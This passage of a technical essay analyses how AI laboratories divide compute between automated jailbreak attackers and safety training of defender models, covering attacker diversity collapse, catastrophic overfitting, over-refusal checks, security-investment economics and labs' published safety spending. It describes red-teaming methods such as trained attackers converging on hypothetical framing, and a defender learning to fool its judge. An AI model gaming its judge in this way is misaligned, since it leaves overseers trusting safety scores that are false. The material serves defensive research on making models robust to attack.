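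The defender probably would not have caught up by training on the same fixed attacks for longer. Liu and colleagues found that it quickly learned to resist nearly all of them, so it would have learned little from further passes. But the laboratory could also have spent the extra time collecting new attacks from an untrained attacker, which would be a fairer comparison with co-training.

The second comparison is better matched because adding ordinary training brought the two methods' running times much closer. Co-training kept a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, but on DAN the success rates were nearly equal, at 10.6% for co-training and 10.4% for fixed attacks. The running times come from smaller models than the success rates do, and running time is only a rough guide to compute. Even so, this is the best evidence among the four methods that attackers that learn are worth some of the compute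 they use.

The AdvGame comparison is harder to interpret. Its "fixed" attacker was still trained to produce prompts in the right format, so freezing it may have saved little compute. The two runs shared an upper limit, but that doesn't establish that they used similar amounts of compute. If they did, the halved attack success rate on WildJailbreak would be good evidence for training the attacker.

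MAGIC's results are also in doubt because Qwen3Guard, the model that supplied the rewards in training, judged most of the tests. On 320 plain harmful requests, attacks succeeded 25% of the time against the original model and 1.9% against the trained one when Qwen3Guard was the judge, but 26% and 13% when GPT-4o was. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scoring scale, but the defender may have learned to give responses that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training a defender with Qwen3Guard and testing it with a different judge, and its safety still improved.

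### Testing the ratio directly

The main ablations of these four methods do not compare different nonzero ratios of attacker to defender updates at equal total compute. Freezing the attacker compares a ratio of zero with a ratio of about one, and removing AdvGRPO's pre-training changes both the ratio and the total compute. The closest direct evidence is still the PATCHER experiment on open models, in which more frequent attacks helped at first and then gave mixed results. But PATCHER's attack was a simulated retraining of the model, not an attacker that learns to write prompts.

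A laboratory could run the missing experiment by fixing the total number of operations and letting the number of steps vary. With the costs from the MAGIC example, a budget of $9{,}000ND$ per starting request in the batch would allow:

| Attacker steps per defender step | Attacker steps | Defender steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 136 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 65 |

Each run should start from the same prepared attacker, so that preparation uses the same amount of compute in all of them, and each ratio should be tested with several seeds. In AdvGRPO, the standard deviation between seeds on WildJailbreak was more than five percentage points even for the full method. With that much variation and three seeds per ratio, a difference of less than about nine points between ratios would be within two standard errors, and the laboratory couldn't be confident that the ratio had caused it.

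## Recognising a wrong split

A laboratory will rarely know the best split before it starts a run, but it can measure signs of a bad one during the run. The internal attacker's success rate isn't enough on its own, because it falls when the defender improves but also when the attacker is too weak or has stopped learning.

### An attacker that is too weak

When the internal attacker is too weak, the defender learns to resist the training attack while stronger attacks keep working. To notice this, the laboratory has to test its checkpoints with both the training attack and stronger ones.

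For example, in the Pythia classifiers that Canale reanalysed, training against random strings never brought the success rate of GCG, a stronger search, below 15%, whereas every spam run that trained against GCG met the 10% target. That comparison favours training against GCG, because those models were tested on the same attack they trained against, but outside attackers can use GCG too.

Training against the weak attack, which used random strings, did help a little. Howe and colleagues report that it cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and that larger models benefited less. They suspect that simple defences can bring a success rate down from almost 100%, but that getting it below 50% takes more sophisticated defences, which models don't learn from random strings.

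More updates would probably not have solved this, because each one would have trained the model on the same uninformative strings. The fix is to spend more search compute on each attack. If total compute is fixed, the laboratory can first run fewer attacks, and take compute from updates only if that doesn't free enough.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Image researchers ran into an extreme version of this problem when they tried to save search compute. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Replacing seven attack steps with this single step lowers search's share of compute from 7/8 to 1/2. But partway through training, the classifier can suddenly lose all its resistance to multi-step attacks, a failure that *Fast is better than free* named catastrophic overfitting.

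Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse. Accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under a multi-step attack but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under the single-step attack used in training. Anyone who measured only the training attack would have thought the defender had become twice as good. Testing on new images doesn't reveal the collapse if the attack stays the same. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example in which accuracy under the single-step attack rose on the test images too, because the model had overfitted to the attack and not to the training data.

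A single gradient step finds the worst alteration only if the gradient is constant across the permitted range. A network can learn a loss that curves so sharply that the gradient at the original image points toward a harmless alteration. The training attack then stops finding failures that still exist.

One of the first remedies was to start the attack from a random alteration. In *Fast is better than free*, this raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 44% with almost no change in training time, but doubling the step size brought the collapse back. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then showed that the random start only raised the largest alteration that training could handle from 6/255 to 9/255 of the brightness range. At 10/255, accuracy was 0% again. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when its gradients at nearby points point in different directions.

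Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods with the same network and training settings. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy measured under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Method | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step training | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET, a newer single-step method | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
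| Multi-step training with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain single-step training stays above 0% here because Pan and Yao kept each run's best checkpoint. GradAlign used most of the time saved by the single step, but LIET nearly matched multi-step training in well under half the time. Spending a small share of compute on search is therefore not a fault in itself, as long as the attack keeps finding real failures.

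The newest remedy is to monitor robustness during training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that a running average of the weights stayed robust while the latest weights collapsed. Pan's method tests the model with a ten-step attack after every epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it did, although only one of them needed it. For that run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by one epoch, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

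Checking the model against a multi-step attack on validation images takes little compute. With 49,000 training images and 1,000 validation images, a ten-step attack on the validation set adds about 10% to the number of passes in plain single-step training. But the monitoring attack has to be much stronger than the training attack. During one collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the model.

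Researchers still disagree about the cause. Pan describes the weights drifting in directions that barely affect the training loss. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor triggered by the training attack. They repair affected models by fine-tuning them or limiting unusually large weights. All this evidence comes from image classifiers, and a language model trained against written attacks may fail more gradually.

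### An attacker that repeats itself

Training against a strong attacker can still improve the defender very little if the attacker has converged on one kind of attack. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this in three co-training runs. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rewarded only for success, and the defender was Phi-4-mini. Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates followed by one defender update in each round.

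Tava measured diversity by turning each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the distance between attacks written for the same request. By the end, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's diversity. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

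An early check of diversity could have been reassuring, because in two of the runs it rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before it fell. The attacker's training also looked healthy throughout, because the share of requests it could learn from rose from 39% to 89%.

Part of the decline may come from longer attacks, which tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of comparable length, the three runs retained about 0.7 of their diversity, with wider margins of error. Tava also looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, so the published intervals are somewhat too narrow.

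The distances can show a loss of diversity that the mix of strategies does not. At the end of the first run, 79% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the third run the most common strategy made up only 32%, yet the distances showed just as large a loss of diversity, so the attacks must have become more alike within each strategy. *DACE* (2026) defines strategy collapse by the entropy of the mix, which measures from 0 to 1 how evenly the attacks are spread over a fixed list of strategies. For successful attacks, entropy fell below 0.4 in Tava's first run but never below 0.6 in the third. A laboratory that set its alarm at 0.5 would have missed the third run's loss of diversity, so it should track both entropy and distance.

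### What causes the narrowing

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then tried to find the cause by repeating the experiment in three versions. One used the same co-training as before, one froze the defender, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 attacker updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
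| Diversity retained after 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Co-training can't be necessary for the attacker to narrow, because it narrowed even faster against a fixed defender. Updating the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates.

Smaller steps also delayed the loss of diversity, but mainly by slowing the attacker's learning. The half-step attacker kept more diversity after 24 updates. However, when Tava compared checkpoints at which 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, it retained 0.71 of its diversity, while the co-trained attacker retained 0.87.

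That leaves the reward as the most likely cause. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. A new attack that resembled an earlier success was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than one that resembled a failure. Rewarding only success therefore pushes the attacker towards what already works, and nothing in the reward offsets this. By the end of the co-trained run, more than 80% of the training attacks opened with the same four words.

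This explanation is still an inference, because none of the three versions changed the reward. Each version was also run only once. The co-trained and frozen versions were set up identically for the first two updates, but their diversity already differed by 0.16 at that point.

If the reward is causing the narrowing, the fix is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success, as *DACE* does. The usual methods for keeping a model's outputs varied may not be enough, since two of them failed to stop the narrowing in AdvGRPO. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues instead trained the attacker against a varied group of defenders, because in early experiments with a single defender it often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Tava's frozen-defender result doesn't contradict this, because it tested only one defender at a time.

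### Paying for repetition

Once the attacker has narrowed its range of strategies, more search compute mostly produces more attacks of the same kinds. Between the first three and last three batches of attacks in Tava's original runs, successes rose from 541 to 5,616 for the same number of attacks, and the share using hypothetical framing rose from 14% to 63%. That one strategy accounted for about 68% of the additional successes. The attacker also found more successes of most other kinds, but they became a smaller part of what the defender received.

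In the first run, about 12,300 of the attacker's 36,864 training attacks succeeded, but the recipe allowed the defender to use at most 64 per round, or 768 in total. About 94% of the successful attacks went unused. Tava was studying the attacker, so this was not a flaw in the experiment. In a run meant to produce a safer model, though, a growing number of unused successful attacks would be the clearest sign that too much compute is going to the search for attacks.

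The laboratory can then follow the cost rule and move compute from search to updates. It can also choose the failures more carefully, for example by taking equal numbers from each strategy. In Tava's co-trained version, the training examples followed the attacker's mix of strategies, and the share using hypothetical framing grew from 16% to 56% within six rounds.

### A defender too far ahead

The opposite problem is an attacker that rarely wins. Training methods that compare a group of attacks on the same request then get no learning signal from groups in which every attack fails.

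With independent attempts and a success rate of $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

For groups of 16, as in Tava's experiments, this gives:

| Attack success rate | Groups that teach the attacker something |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The real share of groups with mixed results will usually be lower than the formula gives, because some requests are harder than others. Early in Tava's runs, when about 4.2% of attacks succeeded, the formula gave 50%, but only 39% of groups were mixed. A laboratory should therefore count the mixed groups directly. Tava's rules skipped an attacker update if fewer than 4 of the 96 groups were mixed, and ended the run after six skips in a row, though neither rule ever took effect.

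If the attacker has fallen behind, pausing the defender's updates or moving compute to the attacker's training lets it catch up. A judge that gives partial credit also helps. At a success rate of 1%, making the groups larger is less efficient than running more small ones. One group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing both successes and failures, while four groups of 16 produce an average of 0.6 such groups for the same compute.

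The laboratory should first check whether the defender needs any more training. If a new, stronger attacker also fails with the budget outsiders are likely to have, the run can end.

### An overtrained defender

Too much training on attacks can make the defender refuse harmless requests, lose general ability or become vulnerable again to earlier attacks. The success rate of current attacks doesn't measure any of these problems, so each needs its own test.

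The test for over-refusal is a fixed set of harmless requests, some plain and some that look suspicious. The set has to be large enough to check the limit on refusals. Tava allowed refusals to rise by at most 5 percentage points and checked this on 56 harmless prompts. Even if a model refused none of them, its true refusal rate could be as high as 5.2%.

The timing of the refusals helps identify the cause. If they keep rising after the attack success rate has levelled off, the laboratory is probably overtraining, and it can return to an earlier checkpoint and use fewer updates. If refusals are high from the start, the harmless examples are more likely the cause, as they probably were in MAGIC's run without an attacker. More search compute may then correct the problem, especially if the attacker also earns a reward for provoking refusals of harmless requests, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

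In experiments on Qwen2.5, Canale set a limit in advance on how much general ability a model could lose. A model met the safety target only if its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within two points of its starting score. The smallest model lost ability during training and met the target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and risky preferences. Without the limit, some of the failed runs could have counted as successes.

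The laboratory can find lost repairs by replaying its saved attacks on later versions of the defender, as *DACE* does. If old attacks start working again, the laboratory should put more of them back into training, within the same update budget. More search won't help much, because the laboratory already has the failures it needs.

### Why success against the training attacker misleads

The training attacker's success rate depends on two models that keep changing. It can fall because the attacker has become predictable, because the defender has learned the attacker's habits (as in catastrophic overfitting), or because the defender has learned to fool the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues block one easy way to fool the judge by giving the defender no reward for answering English requests largely in a non-Latin script.

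The attack success rate can also rise while attacks get worse. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other for three cycles. The success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the average score for how convincing the harmful answers were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have missed that fall and concluded that the defender was getting worse at resisting attacks.

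The laboratory can check whether one side has changed by holding the other fixed. Tava tested every version of the attacker against the original defender, so any increase in success had to come from the attacker. A fixed set of attacks can show whether the defender has improved, though only against those attacks.

### Reserving compute for an evaluation attacker

An attacker that had no part in the defender's training should test the finished defender. This attacker should start work once the defender's weights are final, and be able to query the defender and adapt to its responses, as outsiders will. The test should use requests that never appeared in training, a different judge, and at least one kind of attack that the training attacker didn't use. Canale's protocol likewise calls for separate families of attacks in training and testing, although the main Pythia analysis used GCG for both.

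The laboratory should set this compute aside before it calculates the search share, or the training run will tend to use it up. The amount depends on the outside attackers' budget. If they would spend up to \$12,500 on an attack, as in the earlier example, testing 500 requests at that budget would cost \$6.25 million. Testing 20 would cost \$250,000, but even if all 20 attacks failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. A reasonable compromise is to test many requests at low budgets, fit the attack curve, and use a few expensive tests to check whether the curve holds at the highest budget. Testing with an attacker that learns across requests would cost less than these figures, because the requests share the cost of its training.

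An evaluation attacker can be too weak as well. Canale suggests planting failures and counting how many the attacker finds. If it finds 30 of 40 planted failures and 12 natural ones, a first estimate is that there are 16 natural failures. The real number may be higher, since planted failures may be easier to find. Canale also recommends comparing a fixed attacker with one that grows along with the defender, because a fixed attacker may miss more of a stronger model's failures.

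Once the laboratory trains on the evaluation attacker's findings, or uses them to choose between checkpoints, the evaluation is no longer independent. Pan chose checkpoints with the ten-step attack and measured final robustness with AutoAttack. One collapsed run still scored high against the ten-step attack even though its robustness on the test images had disappeared. The laboratory should reserve enough compute for a second evaluation, with new requests and a new attacker, because it will want to repair any serious failures the first one finds.

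### Diagnostic table

| Symptom | Measurement | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack fails but a stronger one works | Both attacks on every checkpoint | Attacker too weak | More compute per attack, or a stable single-step method |
| Success rises while attacks become alike | Distance between attacks and mix of strategies | Reward for success alone | Reward variety, use several defenders |
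| Unused failures pile up | Failures found against failures trained on | Search share too high | More updates, a more varied selection |
| Attacks almost never succeed | Share of groups with mixed rewards | Defender too far ahead, or finished | Test with a fresh attacker, then train the attacker more or stop |
| Harmless requests refused, or ability lost | Plain and disguised harmless requests, general tests | Too many updates, or poor harmless examples | Earlier checkpoint, better harmless examples |
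| Old attacks work again | Replay of saved attacks | Too little training on old failures | Larger share of old attacks in each update |

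## Dividing a laboratory's safety budget

A laboratory can make its model harder to misuse by paying for safety training, testing before release, defences that run with the model (such as classifiers that screen requests and answers), and people who respond when an attack succeeds. Spending more on one can reduce the need for another. For instance, a laboratory that can fix a vulnerability within an hour has less reason to search for every one in advance.

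### Finding flaws first or repairing them faster

Majumdar and Chavan analyse a game that assigns costs to this choice. The defender first pays for discovery, which means finding a flaw before the attacker does, and for repair, which means ending a compromise after the attacker has succeeded. The attacker then decides how hard to search.

Let $a$ be the attacker's search effort (not the exponent of the attack curve), $r$ the rate at which each unit of effort finds flaws, and $m$ the defender's discovery rate. The two sides race to find the flaw, so the probability of a compromise is

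$$p = \frac{ra}{ra + m},$$

which is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. A compromise lasts $1/\mu$ on average, where $\mu$ is the repair rate. If the attacker gains $v$ per unit of time and pays $c_A$ per unit of effort, the expected profit is

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c_A a.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the attacker's best response:

$$a^* = \frac{1}{r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{vrm}{c_A\mu}} - m\right),$$

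or zero if the bracket is negative. The attacker therefore gives up when

$$m\mu \ge \theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

Because the two rates multiply, a defender that doubles its repair rate can halve its discovery rate and still deter the same attacker. The threshold $\theta$ rises with the value of the prize and the attacker's skill, and it doubles if searching takes half as much compute.

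Below the threshold, the probability of compromise under the attacker's best response is $1 - \sqrt{m\mu/\theta}$. Dividing this by $\mu$ gives the expected compromise time, counting cases without a compromise as zero.

As in the simpler contest, full deterrence is impossible if the exponent is below 1, so a laboratory should measure the exponent before it puts any of its budget into deterrence.

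### When to fund discovery, repair, both or neither

The defender loses $L$ for each unit of time that a compromise lasts. It starts with some discovery capability and some repair capability, and can increase either at a fixed price per unit. It should fund a capability until the last unit saves only as much as it costs, and spend nothing on it if even the first unit costs more than it saves.

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, $L$ is 8, $\theta$ is 4 and both rates start at 1. Without further investment, the attacker succeeds half the time, the expected compromise time is 0.5 and the expected loss is 4. At that point, extra discovery saves 2 per unit and extra repair saves 6. The defender should therefore fund neither if discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6. It should deter the attacker completely if discovery costs at most 1 or repair at most 0.25. In all other cases,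 it should fund one or both and accept some risk.

Their formulas give these results for five pairs of prices:

| Price of discovery | Price of repair | Spent on discovery | Spent on repair | Compromise probability | Expected compromise time | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.17 | 0 | 33% | 0.333 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.30 | 36% | 0.217 | 3.03 |
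| 1.5 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 33% | 0.204 | 3.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0% | 0 | 2.26 |

Majumdar and Chavan work through the fourth case, with discovery at 1.5 and repair at 2. The best discovery rate is 1.089 and the best repair rate is 1.633. The compromise probability falls from a half to a third, and the expected compromise time falls from 0.5 to 0.204. If the unit of time is ten days and the unit of money is \$1 million, the defender spends \$1.4 million to cut its expected loss from \$4 million to \$1.63 million.

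The defender funds both discovery and repair in this case, but about 90% of the money goes to repair. Discovery is barely worth funding. The defender would buy none at a price above about 1.56, and leaving it out at a price of 1.5 would raise the total cost by less than 0.1%. Deterring the attacker completely would cost 3.43, which is more than the 3.03 the defender pays in spending and expected losses when it accepts some risk.

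The best plan shifts towards repair when attacks cost less. In another experiment, Majumdar and Chavan priced discovery at 0.6 and repair at 1.2, and varied the attacker's cost of searching. When searching cost an eighth of its usual price, the best plan put all new money into repair. Its total cost was 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender that could buy only discovery. At a quarter of the usual price, both defenders suffered a compromise 58% of the time, but the expected compromise time was 0.25 for the one that could buy repair and 0.58 for the other.

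All these parameters are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan did not fit them to data on real attacks. They checked their formulas against numerical optimisation in 300 random cases, which tests the mathematics but not whether the game resembles a laboratory's situation.

The game treats automated testing and human testers as interchangeable, so all the discovery money goes to whichever is cheaper per flaw found. But a laboratory may want both because they miss different things, a possibility that the coverage theorems in the same paper allow for. The game also assumes that harm stops when the repair is finished. This is reasonable for an agent that leaks data until someone fixes it, but not for dangerous instructions that an attacker has already copied.

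### How much to spend in total

Solving the game gives both the total budget and its division, but it requires several quantities that a laboratory may not know. An older result gives a rough limit on the total from much less information. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information by weighing each dollar spent against the expected loss it prevents.

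Suppose the expected loss is $E$ without further spending and $Ee^{-kz}$ after spending $z$, where $k$ measures how productive the spending is. The company minimises $z + Ee^{-kz}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z^* = \frac{\ln(kE)}{k}, \qquad \frac{z^*}{E} = \frac{\ln(kE)}{kE}.$$

The function $\ln(y)/y$ is never greater than $1/e$, so the company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss. If the expected loss is \$10 million, it should spend at most \$3.7 million, which would leave an expected loss of \$3.7 million. If security spending is much more productive, so that $kE$ is 10, it should spend only \$2.3 million and would expect to lose \$1 million. If $kE$ is 1 or less, it should spend nothing.

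This exponential curve is one of two families that Gordon and Loeb considered. In the other, the breach probability falls as a power of spending:

$$S(z) = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}},$$

where $v$ is the breach probability without further spending. The same 37% limit applies to both families, but maximising the ratio for a fixed $\beta$ gives a tighter limit for the power law:

$$\frac{z^*}{E} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\right)^{\beta+1}.$$

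This is 19% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 25% when it is 1, and it approaches 37% only when $\beta$ is very large. The power-law family is more relevant to adversarial training, because in the contest formula a low attack success rate falls roughly as a power of defence compute. If the defence exponent $d$ were 0.5 and money bought compute at a constant price, a laboratory that followed the 37% rule could spend almost twice as much as it should.

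### Where the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every curve that meets their conditions. It doesn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a finite amount of money can remove completely:

$$S(z) = v\left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^k \quad \text{for } z < b,$$

and zero once spending reaches $b$. The best spending can then be as much as

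$$\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{k-1}$$

of the expected loss. This approaches 50% as $k$ falls towards 2. Willemson shows that a slightly altered curve meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and has the same optimum. Dropping only the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous allows $k$ to approach 1, and the limit then approaches 100%.

Some of a laboratory's choices resemble Willemson's curve more than an exponential one. Each further round of adversarial training may remove part of the remaining risk, but taking away an agent's permission to send money removes all of the risk that it will misuse that permission. It can be worth paying much more than 37% of the expected loss for a measure that does this.

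Spending above the limit can also be worthwhile when the attacker responds to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) finds that a rational defender may spend up to the whole potential loss, and concludes that Gordon and Loeb's model recommends too little spending for a broad range of systems. The same effect appears in Majumdar and Chavan's game. In the last row of the table above, the defender spends 2.26 to deter the attacker, or 56% of its original expected loss of 4. The last dollars are valuable because they help make the attacker give up, which brings the loss to zero at a finite cost.

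*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that the original model also treats the chance of an attack, the system's vulnerability and the size of the loss as constant over time. For a language model, one published jailbreak can lead to thousands of attacks in a few days, so a budget based on an average month could be too small during such a surge.

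For AI laboratories, the largest omission may be harm to other people, which Gordon and colleagues included in a 2015 extension. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), they found that this harm raises the best investment for society by at most 37% of the expected harm. If a laboratory expected to lose \$10 million itself and cause \$50 million of harm to others, the most worth spending would be \$3.7 million for its own interests and about \$22 million for society's. A laboratory that counts only its own lawsuits and lost customers will therefore spend too little, even if it divides the money perfectly.

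### Paying for tests before choosing defences

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already knows what its spending will protect. A laboratory often doesn't know where its model is weakest, so it can pay to find out first. *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) models this choice for companies that hire people to attack their systems.

In this model, each part of a system needs its own protection, which costs 1 unit per round. The defender has ranked the parts by how cheap they probably are to exploit, but the ranking may be wrong. The defender first chooses how many of the top-ranked parts to protect. In each later round, it can buy a penetration test, which may reveal the weakest unprotected part early enough to protect it. An attacker then exploits the weakest part still unprotected, if that is profitable, and the defender learns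 of the weakness from the loss.

Suppose that ten weak points remain, a successful attack costs 25, and a test costs 0.5 and always succeeds. Without tests, the defender learns about all ten from attacks and loses 250. With a test in every round, tests reveal five and attacks reveal the other five. The accounts for the testing are then:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Attack losses avoided | 125 |
| Cost of five tests | 2.5 |
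| Cost of protecting parts of the system earlier | 30 |
| Net gain | 92.5 |

The tests account for only 8% of the added spending, most of which pays for repairing the problems they reveal. A laboratory that budgets for a large red team but not for the repairs would get little of the gain.

In Böhme and Félegyházi's own numerical example, the best plan with tests starts testing in the first round and also protects against fewer threats at the outset than the best plan without them. The advantage of testing grows at first as the ranking becomes less reliable, then shrinks and levels off once neither plan protects anything in advance. At its peak, this advantage is about 50 percentage points of return on security spending. When a test costs ten times as much as a round of protection, testing can lower the return per dollar, although it may still raise the defender's total profit.

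They also prove that a defender who starts testing should continue until the system is secure. This conclusion doesn't apply well to language models, because they assume that weak points don't become harder to find as the system improves, that every repair works, and that no new weak points appear. Their attackers also don't react to the defence, whereas Majumdar and Chavan's attacker does.

Protections can also interfere with each other. Böhme and Moore (2010), whose model underlies the work on penetration testing, point out that when defences conflict, so that each makes others more expensive, diminishing returns follow from the model and don't have to be assumed. For a laboratory, a stricter classifier and more safety training might both add refusals of harmless requests, and together they could push refusals over a limit that neither would exceed alone.

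### Harm that no one can repair

Responding after an incident does little good if the damage is permanent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents that act for financial institutions. A wrong payment may be reversible, but a corrupted settlement ledger or a sudden mass sale may not be.

In one of their models, a defender divides a budget $B$ between detection, $S_D$, and prevention, $B - S_D$. Detection reduces reversible harm but pushes attackers towards irreversible harm that detection can't stop. Prevention means removing a dangerous permission, or reducing the number of institutions that depend on the same AI model. The total risk is

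$$\rho = b_0e^{-S_D} + \lambda(1+\delta S_D)e^{-2(B-S_D)},$$

where $b_0$ is the initial reversible harm, $\lambda$ is the attacker's capability and $\delta$ measures how strongly detection diverts attackers. At $S_D = 0$, a little detection lowers the risk only if $\lambda$ is below

$$\lambda^* = \frac{b_0e^{2B}}{2+\delta}.$$

If the attacker's capability is above that threshold, the whole budget should go to prevention. With $B$, $b_0$ and $\delta$ all equal to 1, the threshold is about 2.46. Against an attacker with a capability of 1, about a quarter of the budget should go to detection. Against one with a capability of 3.69, spending everything on prevention gives a risk of 1.50, while splitting the budget evenly gives 2.65.

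The threshold also rises steeply with the budget, from 2.46 to 18.2 when $B$ doubles, so a well-funded defender can put some of its budget into detection even against a much stronger attacker. These numbers are illustrative too, and the conclusion depends on the assumed curves. Nagaraj and Lee assume that prevention reduces irreversible harm at twice the exponential rate at which detection reduces reversible harm.

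Adversarial training does not fit neatly on either side, because it makes an agent less likely to misuse a permission but leaves the permission in place. The finance model therefore suggests that, for irreversible harms, a laboratory should first consider whether the agent needs the permission at all, which may take no compute. It does not show that a laboratory facing strong attackers should put its whole safety budget into training.

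Nagaraj and Lee also warn against buying many copies of the same monitor. If the errors of $N$ monitors have a correlation of $c$, averaging their outputs leaves a fraction

$$\frac{1-c}{N} + c$$

of a single monitor's error variance. With a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors leave 37% and a thousand still leave about 30%. A laboratory that runs several monitors built on the same model may do better to replace some of them with a different kind than to add more.

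### What laboratories disclose

An outsider who wants to apply any of these models to a real laboratory needs to know what the laboratory spends. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. Its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it still upheld the commitment,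 which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

Part of the dispute is over what the 20% meant. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI had not settled whether it had promised 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. A fixed amount of compute also becomes a smaller share as a company's total compute grows. If OpenAI had set aside 5% of its 2023 compute each year while its total compute tripled annually (an invented rate), the share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth.

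Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, we could not have worked out the split between attack and defence from the figure, because it covered alignment research in general, much of which involves neither an internal attacker nor safety training.

Laboratories have described their automated attackers in more detail. In December 2025, OpenAI explained that it had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find prompt injections against the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and had then trained the agent against those attacks. Google DeepMind described a similar process for Gemini in 2025, in which it ran automated attacks on the model's tool use and fine-tuned the model on the results. These accounts show that both companies spend money on both attack and defense, but they don't include budgets.

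OpenAI's statement about GPT-Red is more informative because it compares the compute used to train the attacker with the reinforcement-learning stage of its production models, but it covers only the attack side. Suppose that stage used 100 units of compute, so GPT-Red also used about 100. If OpenAI then used 10 units to train GPT-5.6 on the attacks, the search share would be 91%. If it used 100, the share would be 50%. If it used 10 but divided the attacker's compute evenly among five models, the share for each model would be 67%.

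Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a defence that runs with the model, screening conversations for attempts to get dangerous information. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Anthropic reported that a redesigned version added about 1% to compute. This version screens every conversation with a check that uses little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

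These percentages cover only defence. The 23.7% excludes the thousands of hours people spent trying to break the first version of the classifiers during development. Running a classifier, like longer reasoning, takes more compute as the number of conversations grows.

A laboratory's spending can understate the effort that goes into attacking its models, because outside organisations do some of the testing. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, an independent evaluator, among the organisations that have tested its models. If a government institute pays its own staff to attack a model, the laboratory benefits from work it doesn't have to count as spending.

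The disclosures therefore cover different parts of the budget:

| Disclosure | Attack | Defence | Enough to calculate a split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Not separated | Not separated | No |
| Compute used to train GPT-Red | Yes | No | No, it needs the update compute |
| Added compute for Anthropic's classifiers | No | Yes | No, it needs the cost of development and testing |
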